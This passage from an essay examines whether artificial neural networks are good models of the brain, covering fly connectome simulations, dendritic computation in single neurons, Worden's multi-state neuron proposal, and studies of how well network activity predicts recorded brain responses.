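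Some of his figures are doubtful. He gives the fly about 65,000 neurons, half the published number. Lin and colleagues also report a later version of the map with 139,255 neurons. His low count roughly doubles the average number of synapses per neuron, from about 1,000 to 2,000, but it doesn't directly affect the dilution factor, which is a ratio.

The mean of 1.8% is also less informative than it seems, because it mostly reflects how many inputs a neuron has. The shares of a neuron's inputs add up to 100%, so their average is one divided by the number of inputs. Worden counts an average of 53 input neurons, and 1/53 is 1.9%. Lin and colleagues' stricter rule for counting connections leaves about 20, which would make the average share about 5%.

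By this measure, dilution is much more severe in artificial networks than in flies. If a transformer unit has 10,000 equally weighted inputs, each contributes a share of 0.01%, which is 1/180 of Worden's mean for the fly. Transformers still compute, and although Worden notes that large networks share the fly's strong dilution, he doesn't ask how they compute in spite of it.

They manage because inputs can work together. Suppose that each of the 10,000 inputs has a weight of 1 and varies between +1 and −1. If the inputs are unrelated, most of their variation cancels out. Someone who tosses 10,000 coins will typically get a difference of about 100 between heads and tails, which is the square root of 10,000. Inputs that rise and fall together do not cancel, so 100 of them add up to 100. If m of a unit's n inputs carry the same signal and the rest are unrelated, then:

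signal ÷ noise ≈ m ÷ √(n − m)

With 10,000 inputs, one input gives a ratio of 0.01, a hundred coordinated inputs give about 1, and 500 give about 5. So 5% of the inputs can dominate the rest. For a fly neuron with 53 inputs, one input gives 0.14, ten give 1.5, and twenty give 3.5. Training can raise the ratio further by giving irrelevant inputs weights close to zero.

This calculation is limited because noise that affects many inputs at once, such as a change in how alert the animal is, adds up just as a signal does. It also shows only that a diluted network can compute, and experiments must determine whether real inputs are coordinated. Ding and colleagues' results from the mouse are encouraging, because a neuron whose inputs respond to similar things will often receive them together.

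Worden considers whether neurons work in parallel groups, but tests a very strict version of the idea. He looked for pairs of neurons that closely resemble each other in both their inputs and their outputs, and found no partner for about 7,500 of the 8,000 neurons he sampled. But neurons can reinforce one another without matching this closely. They only have to signal the same target at the same time, regardless of where else they send signals.

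Noise also need not spread as widely as the short routes through the brain might suggest. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* models how activity would spread through the fly's wiring, and finds that small, largely independent groups of neurons describe it best. The model predicts that stimulating one group has little effect on neurons outside it, but according to the paper, experiments on living brains must test how far signals really travel. Even so, dilution alone is no reason to think that neurons with fixed synapses cannot compute, and it does not distinguish brains from artificial networks.

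### Simulations built from the fly's wiring

If wiring matters to a model, a model that copies an animal's wiring should predict things about that animal. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a simulation of about 127,400 fly neurons from the connectome. All the neurons follow the same simple rule and fire when their voltage reaches a threshold. Each incoming spike changes the voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between the two neurons, and the direction of the change depends on the chemical that the sending neuron is thought to release. The researchers did not train the simulation, and they chose only one number freely, the strength of a single synapse.

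They then activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 helps lift it. In the simulation, MN9 fired in all 100 runs. After the researchers shuffled the connection weights at random, it fired in only 1 of 100.

They also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, in the simulation and, using light, in living flies. Eleven types made MN9 fire in the simulation, and ten of these made real flies extend the proboscis. Four of the other 95 types also made real flies extend it. The simulation was therefore right about 101 types, but guessing "no effect" every time would have been right about 92.

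A more impressive prediction involved taste neurons called Ir94e, which other researchers had linked to an attraction to mild salt. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited MN9. Activating them in living flies made the flies extend the proboscis less often towards a weak sugar solution, but not towards a strong one. The simulation had predicted both results. Of the 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding the test of 106 types.

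The sugar signal neither died out nor flooded the brain, activating 45 neurons at the weakest stimulus and 455 at the strongest. This is only partial evidence against Worden, because the simulated neurons are silent until stimulated, so the simulation lacks the background noise he worries about. Inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing, so the simulation fails on circuits that work by lifting inhibition. It also leaves out electrical junctions between neurons and slower chemical signals. Shiu and colleagues suspect that omitting one such chemical signal explains why it misjudged a neuron type that flies need for feeding.

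In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) trained a network with the wiring of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. They took the connections and their relative strengths from the connectome, which doesn't include how quickly each neuron reacts or how strong a single synapse is. They assumed that neurons of the same type share these properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They adjusted these numbers by backpropagation until the network could estimate motion in short film clips, without using any recordings of brain activity.

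They trained 50 versions of the network and compared its neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the versions correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more to brightening or to darkening for all 32 neuron types where experimenters already knew the answer. They also predicted that the types called T4 and T5 detect the direction of movement, as they do in real flies.

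Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the real wiring and random values for the 734 numbers, the network still got the brightness preferences right but did poorly on direction. With training and only a rough description of which neuron types connect to which, it predicted neural activity poorly. Even with both, the 50 versions differed. One kind of T4 neuron responds to upward motion in the animal, but it preferred downward motion in some versions and had no preference in others. The versions with the correct preference had slightly lower errors on the film clips, so performance on the training task helped to identify the right mechanism.

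Lappalainen and colleagues also tested why the wiring was so informative. They built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then trained copies with the same connections but different weights. When the originals had only 10% of the possible connections, the correlation between their activity and that of the copies was 0.85. At 80%, it fell to 0.38. In a sparse network, the connections rule out most ways of doing the task. By the same reasoning, a connectome of a transformer's dense layers would be nearly useless without the weights, because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

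More recent work has extended these methods to movement. Kyllmann and Keesey describe simulations of the male fly's nerve cord that identified three neurons able to generate the rhythm of walking. The simulations also suggested that an untested neuron, DNb08, would produce rhythmic leg movements. When experimenters activated it in living flies, the legs moved rhythmically, but not as they do in walking.

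### When the wrong wiring works just as well

To test whether real wiring is responsible for a good result, researchers compare the connectome with random versions of it, since other wiring might have done equally well. The outcome depends on what the random versions preserve. A strict control keeps each neuron's number of inputs and outputs but changes its partners. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compares the real wiring of the fly's visual system with such a control and with a simpler random network. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) cites a finding by Dhiman (2026) that the real wiring's advantage over the strict control largely disappears when both networks start training from the same random values.

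The fly's internal compass is a circuit that keeps track of which way the animal is facing. In a pilot experiment for *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), researchers trained networks with real and shuffled versions of its wiring to remember a heading. Networks with 70% of their connections moved remembered it as well over 40 steps as networks with the real wiring. But the activity patterns formed a ring, as one would expect for compass directions, in all four successful networks with real wiring and in none of the 12 shuffled networks. The samples are small, but they suggest that training can produce a different mechanism that remembers the heading equally well.

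The features of the wiring that matter also depend on what one wants to explain. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) simulates a fly larva's brain without training. The overall size of the response depends mainly on the number and strength of the connections between neurons. The exact wiring determines where particular inputs go and shapes activity patterns in the mushroom body, a region important for learning.

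Realistic behaviour is especially weak evidence that the wiring is right. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's connectome to control a simulated fly's body, which seems to show that the wiring suits the body. But in *The digital sphinx* (2026), John Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected a roundworm's connectome to a simulated fly. They trained an additional artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the fly walked very realistically. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't explain the walking. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Mineault makes a similar criticism of viral videos in which the male fly's connectome appears to play computer games. In the video that gave the article its title, the system had learned a single music track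 and made little use of its visual input.

So wiring matters mainly when a model has to explain what particular neurons do. If the model only has to perform a task, training can usually compensate for the wrong connections. A transformer cannot explain the fly's neurons in this way, because none of its units corresponds to MN9 or a T4 neuron, so the critics are right about large language models on this point. But the simulations that made successful predictions were also networks of simple units, and Lappalainen and colleagues trained theirs with backpropagation. The objection therefore applies to the particular wiring of transformers, not to connectionist models in general. The simulations also leave open how animals learn, because the connections in Shiu and colleagues' simulation never change, and Lappalainen and colleagues used training only to estimate numbers missing from the connectome.

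## What a single neuron can do

Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly brain in which every neuron followed the same simple rule, yet the simulation predicted real behaviour well. Living neurons are more complicated, and some critics think an artificial neuron is too simple to represent one. Worden remarks that a specialised bacterium could almost do what a neuron does in the standard model.

### Computation in dendrites

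Many dendrites process their inputs locally before passing them to the cell body, so a neuron can compute more than the single weighted sum that an artificial unit computes. One reason is the NMDA receptor, a protein at many excitatory synapses. It lets in much current only if the synapse has received the chemical glutamate and the voltage around it is already raised. A single active synapse barely opens its NMDA receptors. When several neighbouring synapses are active within tens of milliseconds, each raises the voltage for the others, more receptors open, and the branch can produce a spike of its own. Ten inputs on one branch can therefore have a larger effect than the same ten scattered over the cell.

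*CADC* (2025), an engineering paper on computer chips that borrow from dendrites, gives a simple formula for such a neuron:

y = v₁f(s₁) + v₂f(s₂) + … + vₖf(sₖ)

Here s₁ is the weighted sum of the inputs on the first branch, f is the branch's local nonlinear response, and v₁ is the strength of that branch's effect on the cell body. The same formula describes a small network with one middle layer, where each branch is a unit in that layer.

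An extra layer lets a network compute exclusive or, which a single unit can't do. Suppose a unit fires when the weighted sum of its two inputs exceeds a threshold. It must stay silent when neither input is active, so the threshold can't be below zero. It must fire when only one input is active, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The sum of the weights then exceeds it too, so the unit also fires when both inputs are active, even though it should stay silent then.

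A branch can compute exclusive or if its response rises and then falls as the input grows. According to *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Gidon and colleagues found such dendrites in human cortex. In these dendrites, local spikes are largest when the input just reaches the threshold, and stronger input weakens them. If one active input gives a response of 1 and two give 0.3, a cell body that fires above 0.5 computes exclusive or. Gidon and colleagues measured the response in real neurons but showed only in a computer model that it could produce exclusive or.

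Branches that simply spike when enough inputs coincide can solve a related problem. Suppose a neuron should respond to a red circle or a blue square, but not to a red square or a blue circle. The two right pairs contain the same four inputs as the two wrong pairs, so a single weighted sum gives both sets the same combined total, and the right pairs can't both exceed a threshold that both wrong pairs stay below. A neuron can solve this with "red" and "circle" on one branch and "blue" and "square" on another, if each branch spikes only when both its inputs are active. Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected* describes an experiment in which French researchers used lasers to release glutamate onto real neurons, and single neurons solved a shape-and-colour task that no single artificial unit can. But as *Glutamate spillover drives robust all-or-none dendritic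 plateau potentials* points out, nobody knows whether single neurons solve such problems in living animals.

A neuron can compute some functions that a single artificial unit cannot, even if its dendrites don't spike. Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013) showed in *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions* that it is enough for a branch's response to level off as its input grows. Such a neuron can respond to two inputs on different branches and ignore two on the same branch.

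### Copying a neuron with a deep network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by looking for an artificial network that could imitate it. They first tested this method on a simple model neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total fade with time and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit copied it almost perfectly.

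They then took a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex. The simulation divides the dendrites into segments, each with its own electrical equations. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the simulated cell and recorded when it fired. They used backpropagation to train networks to predict from the preceding input whether the cell would fire in a given millisecond.

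Fully connected networks failed, even when they were wide and deep. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at successive moments, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units each. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, this network assigned a higher spike probability to the first about 99% of the time. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are needed.

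When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units copied it equally well. So most of the need for a deep network came from these receptors. Other mechanisms also contributed, because a single hidden unit, which had been enough to copy the simplest neuron, was not enough to copy this cell.

Seven layers of 128 units make 896 in total, and *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the number at about 600 to 900. Beniaguev and colleagues warn that their measure is an upper bound, since a better search might find a much smaller network. They also copied a simulated neuron receiving random input, so their result concerns what a neuron could compute rather than what it does in a working brain.

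Later work has used the method to compare species. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* found that human neurons are harder to copy than rat neurons, mainly because their dendrites are larger and branch differently, and their NMDA receptors are denser and more strongly nonlinear. Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026) presents this as a possible reason for human intelligence, but a neuron that is harder to copy isn't necessarily more useful.

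*What can a neuron compute* (2026) used the artificial copy to tune a simulated rat neuron. Backpropagation through the copy determined how to adjust the strengths and positions of the neuron's synapses. The tuned neuron classified images and sounds far better than a single standard unit. It also solved exclusive or and its ten-input version, in which the neuron must detect whether an odd number of inputs is active, so changing any one input reverses the right answer. Collapsing the dendrites or removing their nonlinear responses sharply reduced performance. These results are strong evidence that one cell could do the work of a small network, but they don't show that an animal's neuron could learn such settings.

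### Dendrites in living animals

Evidence from living mice is more mixed. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded the voltage in the cell body and several dendrites of the same cortical neuron at once. The voltages mostly rose and fell together, whereas branches that compute separately should often have different voltages. In awake mice, they saw about three brief local spikes a minute, and none of them made the cell fire.

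Yet when the researchers stimulated a single branch with light, the response stayed mainly in that branch. They infer that the branches usually behaved alike because their inputs were similar. The mice were sitting quietly or under anaesthesia, which may require little separate computation in the branches.

*Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (2026) reports a different result in mice that had something to learn. Researchers recorded from CA3, part of a brain region involved in memory and navigation, while the mice explored a virtual environment for rewards. They found that a neuron's dendrites contain several units that can act independently of the cell body. Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, reports that when the rewards moved in familiar surroundings, some dendrites kept activity related to the old locations. In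 an entirely new environment, the outer dendrites represented the new locations before the cell body did. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told Mesa that some of this apparent independence could come from the surrounding network, because CA3 neurons are densely connected to one another.

New evidence also supports the standard unit. Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026) describes an analysis by the Yale physicist Christopher Lynn, who separated neural activity into the effects of individual inputs, combinations of inputs, and noise. Individual inputs accounted for 90% of the activity in mice and 60% to 70% in roundworms, whereas Lynn had expected about a third. This suggests that adding up inputs is a good approximation most of the time. Dendritic computation could still be rare but important, since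 a neuron that only occasionally computed an exclusive-or would hardly change the average.

### Neuromodulators and astrocytes

A neuron's behaviour also depends on neuromodulators, chemicals such as acetylcholine and dopamine that change how neurons respond to their inputs. Wong-Campos and colleagues found that a neuron's recent firing affected how strongly its spikes travelled back into the outer dendrites. Earlier experiments on anaesthetised rats had found no such effect, and Wong-Campos's team suggests that higher acetylcholine in awake animals may explain the difference. Brains also contain astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that touch many synapses. Worden cites estimates that they make up as many as 40% of human brain cells and that some contact a million synapses. Neuroscientists once thought that astrocytes mainly kept neurons supplied and healthy, but that view is changing. Worden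 speculates that they also carry information between neurons and switch synapses on and off. The standard artificial unit has no counterpart to either neuromodulators or astrocytes.

### Worden's multi-state neurons

Worden thinks neurons themselves switch synapses off, which would also solve the dilution problem he sees in the fly's wiring. In his proposal, a spike arriving at a "controlling" synapse makes it release a chemical messenger inside the neuron. The messenger travels along the cell's internal fibres to the cell body, where chemical reactions amplify it and convert it into other messengers. These travel out to "controlled" synapses and silence some of them. With N kinds of messenger, each present or absent, a neuron could have about 2ᴺ states, so ten kinds would allow 1,024. In each state, perhaps only two or three of the neuron's roughly fifty input neurons would still affect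 it.

The mechanism would be slow. Worden takes a typical mammalian dendrite to reach about 500 micrometres from the cell body, and the fastest transport to cover 10 micrometres a second:

500 ÷ 10 = 50 seconds

A signal that travelled in from one distant synapse and out to another would take 100 seconds, not counting the reactions in between. A messenger from a synapse only 50 micrometres from the cell body could reach it in five seconds. Worden accepts that such signalling is too slow for immediate responses but thinks it could serve memory and learning.

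Worden illustrates the benefit with object recognition. A brain might describe an animal as a tree, in which the body has limbs, the limbs have digits, and each part has properties such as size and colour. He distinguishes the metadata (the shape of the tree and which properties matter) from the data (the values of those properties). If fixed wiring has to represent the metadata, each possible tree needs its own group of neurons. Metadata of M bits allows about 2ᴹ trees, so 10 bits would require about a thousand groups and 20 bits about a million, most of them idle at any moment.

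A brain could reuse neurons that each had many states. Any 16 free neurons could represent a tree with four parts and twelve properties, with each neuron's state specifying what it currently represented. Worden estimates that the number of neurons would then grow only in proportion to the total number of parts in all the trees.

The example doesn't fit the timing well. Worden estimates that a mammal's brain performs about a hundred partly independent recognition tasks every second, and a neuron that takes nearly a minute to change state can't form a new tree for each one. The states could still help if the brain set them in advance, for instance by preparing to recognise forest animals when the mammal enters a forest.

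The comparison also wrongly assumes that a fixed network must reserve separate neurons for every tree. A transformer uses the same units to process sentences with very different structures, because attention computes temporary connections for each text. Brains may not use attention, but fast changes in activity could do something similar without chemical switching.

Worden has no new experimental evidence and no working model. He says that many design problems remain and that the idea may face a fundamental objection. His main argument for it is that cells perform elaborate chemical computations as an animal grows, and that it would be surprising if evolution had never used this ability for thinking. That is a reason to look for multi-state neurons, but evolution does not produce everything useful.

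### Replacing one neuron with several units

Defenders of network models can accept that a neuron is more powerful than a single unit and reply that several units together can imitate it. Beniaguev and colleagues did this with at most 896 units. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a cortical neuron's complexity lies inside the cell, while a transformer's comes from interactions between layers of units. Defenders can say that the mismatch may therefore come only from comparing the two at the wrong scale, and that researchers should compare a neuron with a small network. This is a good reply to the claim that networks of simple units cannot compute what neurons compute.

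Using a group of units to copy each neuron is a less successful reply to the objection about learning. In such a copy, only the first layer's weights correspond to synapses that experience could change. The later layers represent the cell's fixed physical properties. Ordinary training changes every layer, so the group could match a neuron's present behaviour and still learn differently. Dendrites may even help synapses learn. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* that dendrites can supply synapses with local error signals.

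Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, estimates that a person's brain uses about 6 joules for each spoken word and that language models on current chips use less. But the models do this by processing many users' requests together, so that the requests share the energy used to move the weights through memory. A brain is efficient while handling a single stream of experience. Olin-Ammentorp also estimates that the brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, and most of the 170 AI chips he compares fall below even the lower figure. He counts each synaptic event as one multiplication, so if dendrites do additional work, the brain does more computation per joule than he estimates.

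By a rough calculation, the extra units could use far more energy than a real neuron does. If every unit in Beniaguev and colleagues' seven layers feeds every unit in the next layer, the copy needs at least 6 × 128 × 128, or about 98,000, multiplications per millisecond, which is 98 million a second. At 3.5 trillion operations per joule, that takes about 28 millionths of a watt. Dividing the human brain's 20 watts among its 86 billion neurons gives each one about 0.23 billionths of a watt, roughly 100,000 times less. The real gap is probably narrower, because a large pyramidal neuron uses more than the average and a smaller copy may exist. The gap may still matter for explaining why brains evolved complicated neurons, even though a model of what a neuron computes can leave it out.

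Beniaguev and colleagues copied a simulation of a neuron's electrical behaviour over short periods, so their result also doesn't show how many units it would take to reproduce chemical changes lasting minutes. Modellers could add slow variables that switch connections on and off. Worden suggests building artificial networks of this kind and notes that their states could change quickly because they wouldn't depend on chemical transport. In present-day language models, the nearest thing to these changes of state is in-context learning.

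## Whether similar activity shows a similar mechanism

Networks and brains differ in their wiring and smallest parts, but the activity inside some networks predicts brain activity surprisingly well. This is the strongest evidence for network models of the brain. The usual measure, neural predictivity, is how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity when the network and the brain receive the same pictures or words.

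### How researchers measure the match

In one widely used data set, macaque monkeys looked at 3,200 pictures while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in their inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. Averaging the responses to each picture over 50 repetitions removed much of the random variation. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) uses these recordings in a fairly typical way.

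Researchers show the network the same pictures and record the activity of the units in one layer. They then use a linear map to predict the response at each recording site as a weighted sum of the units' activity, as Cao and Yamins do to compare two monkeys. When a layer has more units than there are pictures, as is often the case, many different sets of weights would fit the responses perfectly, including the noise. Ridge regression reduces this problem by keeping the weights small.

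Kostousov and colleagues tested the map on pictures they had not used to fit it. They divided the pictures into five groups, fitted the map on four (2,560 pictures) and predicted the responses to the other 640. They repeated this until each group had been the test group. The score is based on the correlation between predicted and actual responses, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for useless ones.

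The last step corrects for noise. A neuron doesn't respond identically each time the monkey sees the same picture, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the highest attainable score, called the noise ceiling, from how well a neuron's responses agree across repetitions or how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. They then divide the model's score by the ceiling.

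The correction can make a large difference. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, analysed recordings of people who listened to *The Little Prince* during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in small patches of the brain. For English listeners, Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B reached a correlation of 0.213, and the noise ceiling was 0.251:

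0.213 ÷ 0.251 ≈ 0.85

The model therefore reached 85% of the attainable correlation. But it accounted for only about 4.5% of the raw variation in the signal (0.213 squared), because most of that variation was noise or was unrelated to the story.

Researchers must also choose which layer of the network to compare with each brain area. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* points out that the procedure usually pairs one layer with one area, although modern networks have many more layers than the visual pathway has areas.

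### Results for vision

This line of research began with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014). They trained a network to recognise objects and gave it no brain data. Its top layer still explained about half of the explainable variance (the part that is not noise) in the responses of macaque IT cortex. A lower layer best matched V4, an earlier visual area. Across a large number of candidate networks, those that recognised objects better usually predicted IT better too. Evolution and engineers seemed to have reached similar solutions because of the demands of the task.

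More than a decade later, the figure for still pictures is about the same. Muzellec and Kar (2025) report in *Reverse Predictivity* that good models explain around 50% of the variance in IT, though the pictures and neurons differed, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

Kar (2026), in *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI*, used moving objects to compare several kinds of network with people's perception and macaque IT activity. Predictive world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop, matched best. They also performed well, as people and monkeys did, when Kar disrupted the objects' appearance but preserved their motion. Most networks trained to classify videos performed badly on this test. But no network reproduced how IT activity changes over time. IT's first responses depend mainly on what an object looks like, and later ones carry information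 about its motion regardless of its appearance.

IT also represents where an object is. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) found that it uses coordinates that agree with perceived position, and that current vision networks do not.

### Results for language

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity in people reading and listening. The best transformers predicted nearly all the explainable variance in the responses to sentences. Models better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain responses, while scores on other language tests had little relation to how well a model predicted them. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the brain's language system is adapted for prediction.

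Goldstein and colleagues tested that idea more directly in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022). Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons listened to a half-hour podcast. Their brain activity carried information about the next word before the speaker said it, and afterward reflected how surprising the word was.

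Researchers later studied what makes a language model match brain activity more closely. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025), Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues used recordings of three people who each listened to 10 hours of audiobooks. Sensors outside the head measured the brain's magnetic fields, which change much faster than blood flow. For nine layers in each of 22 language models, the researchers found how long after the start of a word the brain's activity best matched the layer's.

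Early layers matched early brain activity and deep layers matched later activity. For nine models averaged together, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. Within one family of models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 with 14 million parameters to 0.96 with 12 billion, though the 0.44 was not statistically significant. Giving one model more context also raised the correlation, from 0.19 when it received each word alone to 0.93 when it also received the preceding 1,000 words. Most of that increase came within the first 50 words of context.

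Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and language models share a computational path, which seems too strong. Any system that works out meaning in stages has to process a word before its role in the story, so two different mechanisms could produce the same order. The order still constrains the possible mechanisms, because untrained networks did not show it, and models that read a text in both directions showed it much less clearly.

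Guo and colleagues found that the match also depends on the language of the training data. Their 112 participants heard the story in English, Chinese or French. LLaMA-2-7B, whose training text was about 90% English, reached 85% of the noise ceiling for English listeners and 50% for Chinese ones. Baichuan2-7B, which has the same architecture and size but was trained mostly on Chinese, reached 59% for English listeners and 85% for Chinese ones. Each language group was scanned at a different institution, which might explain some of the differences between groups but not why the order of the groups reverses between the two models. A network's resemblance to a listener's brain therefore comes largely from training on the listener's language, not from architecture alone.

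### Language models trained on a child's share of text

A match between networks and the brain would do little to answer the objection about data if it appeared only after training on far more text than any person could read. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language Even After a Developmentally Realistic Amount of Training* (2024), by Hosseini and colleagues, tested whether the match appears with less training.

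They trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They considered 100 million words developmentally realistic because it is close to estimates of how many words children hear in their first ten years. They then measured how well each version predicted fMRI recordings of people reading sentences. In a second experiment, they tested a single GPT-2 model at successive stages of its training on a data set of 9 billion tokens.

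In both experiments, the models' match with brain activity was close to its maximum after about 100 million words of training, and the billions of words after that added little. Some training was necessary, since models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better.

This is probably the best reply to premise 3 that the brain recordings offer. If most of the training data makes no difference to the match, critics can't dismiss the match just by pointing out how much data commercial models are trained on. But an fMRI signal combines the activity of a great many neurons over several seconds, and may be too coarse to reflect what a model learns from its second billion words. A match with an adult's brain also doesn't show that the network learned language as the adult did.

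### Very different networks with similar scores

Storrs and colleagues (2021) stated the problem in their title, *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*. They compared nine network architectures with fMRI recordings of people looking at 62 pictures of objects. They checked whether pictures that produced similar activity in the brain also did so in each network, rather than predicting individual responses.

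Training the networks on object recognition raised the explained variance by 57%. Fitting them to the brain data, by giving some features and layers more weight than others, raised it by another 124%, so much of their agreement with the data seems to have come from the fitting. After both steps, all nine architectures did equally well, which makes their scores poor evidence that the brain uses any particular one of them.

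Researchers had found that even pure language models can predict activity in human visual cortex, and some had suggested that human vision is organised to fit language. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) compared how well vision and language models predicted visual activity in four people and six macaques that saw the same 1,000 captioned pictures. But the results followed much the same pattern in the macaques, which have no language. A caption and a monkey's visual cortex both contain information about what is in the picture, which may be enough for a language model to predict the activity.

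The linear map can also hide differences between the parts of a network and the parts of a brain. Some areas of the human brain respond mostly to faces, bodies or places, and networks have units with similar preferences. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* reports tests in which researchers refitted the map without these units, and then with only these units. The specialised units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the responses of the specialised brain areas. A linear map can therefore predict a face area's responses by combining units that do not individually prefer faces.

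Defenders reasonably answer that the shared success of different networks is itself informative. Storrs and colleagues suggested that the features common to all nine designs, such as a deep series of filters that each cover a small part of the picture, matter more than the differences between the designs. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the activity of each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions. A dimension might group pictures of animals or of red things. They then measured how often each dimension reappeared in other models.

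Human raters could interpret nearly all of the most widely shared dimensions, which mostly concerned kinds of object, but could find no pattern in 78% of the least shared ones. Models with more shared dimensions also better predicted macaque IT activity and people's judgments of similarity. Architecture, training objective, data and size did not explain why some dimensions were shared. These results make it less likely that the agreement with brains is an accident of fitting. They support the view that networks and brains represent similar things, but provide little evidence about how either computes those representations.

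Harder tests can also reveal differences between models that ordinary pictures do not. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), leading vision models appeared to predict brain activity equally well until researchers used them to create images meant to set neurons' firing at precise levels. When the researchers showed these images to monkeys and recorded the response, the models differed in how well their images controlled the firing. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of Storrs's co-authors, discusses a related strategy in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models of the Brain?* (2026). Pictures about which two models make opposite predictions are far more useful for choosing between them than pictures on which they agree.

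### Simple features behind the scores

High scores may also have a mundane explanation. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, focusing on one in which people read short passages during fMRI.

Earlier studies had assigned sentences at random to the fitting set and the test set, so sentences from the same passage were often in both. Brain signals drift slowly, so sentences read close together produce similar recordings whatever they mean. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that encoded only which sentences were close together in time. It outperformed the language models and accounted for most of the variance that those models explained.

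They then kept neighbouring sentences together, so the drift could no longer help. Untrained language models still predicted brain activity to some extent, which some researchers had taken as evidence that the transformer's design is inherently brain-like. But the length of a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for everything these models explained. For trained models, length, position and static word embeddings (a fixed list of numbers for each word, whatever its context) explained most of the score. Sentence structure and the meanings of words in context added a little.

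Hosseini and colleagues used the same kind of reading data, so their absolute scores are open to this criticism. Their comparison between models is somewhat less so. A sentence has the same length and position whether the model was trained on 1 million words or 100 million, so something else must have caused the improvement, though it may have been little more than knowledge of individual words and topics.

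Research on speech has found a similar result. In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance of audio models*, Mesgarani (2026) used electrodes inside the skull to record brain activity while people listened to a podcast, and compared three speech networks with lists of simple features such as the sound spectrum, the speech sounds and the grammar. These features accounted for most of the match between the networks and the brain activity. But the networks also captured something about meaning that the lower-level features did not, and they captured more of it when the models were larger and had more context.

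Some of the match that Feghhi's analysis discounts is also real. A brain that understands speech has to represent speech sounds and word meanings, and a network that learns them from raw sound has learned something the brain also uses. Keshishian and Mischler (2026), in *Parallel hierarchical encoding of linguistic representations in the human auditory cortex*, report that the layers of one speech recogniser progress from sounds to words to meaning and correspond to distinct regions of the cortex. But Feghhi's analysis does undermine the idea that a high score alone shows that the transformer combines words in a similar way to the brain.

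### Prediction and controlled experiments

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers and colleagues, 2023) objects to the whole approach of judging networks by how well they predict brain responses to large collections of pictures. It argues that accurate predictions cannot establish what makes them accurate, because the features in natural pictures vary together. For example, elephants have both a distinctive shape and distinctive skin. A network that recognises them by skin can predict the responses of a brain that recognises them by shape, since almost every picture that shows the shape also shows the skin.

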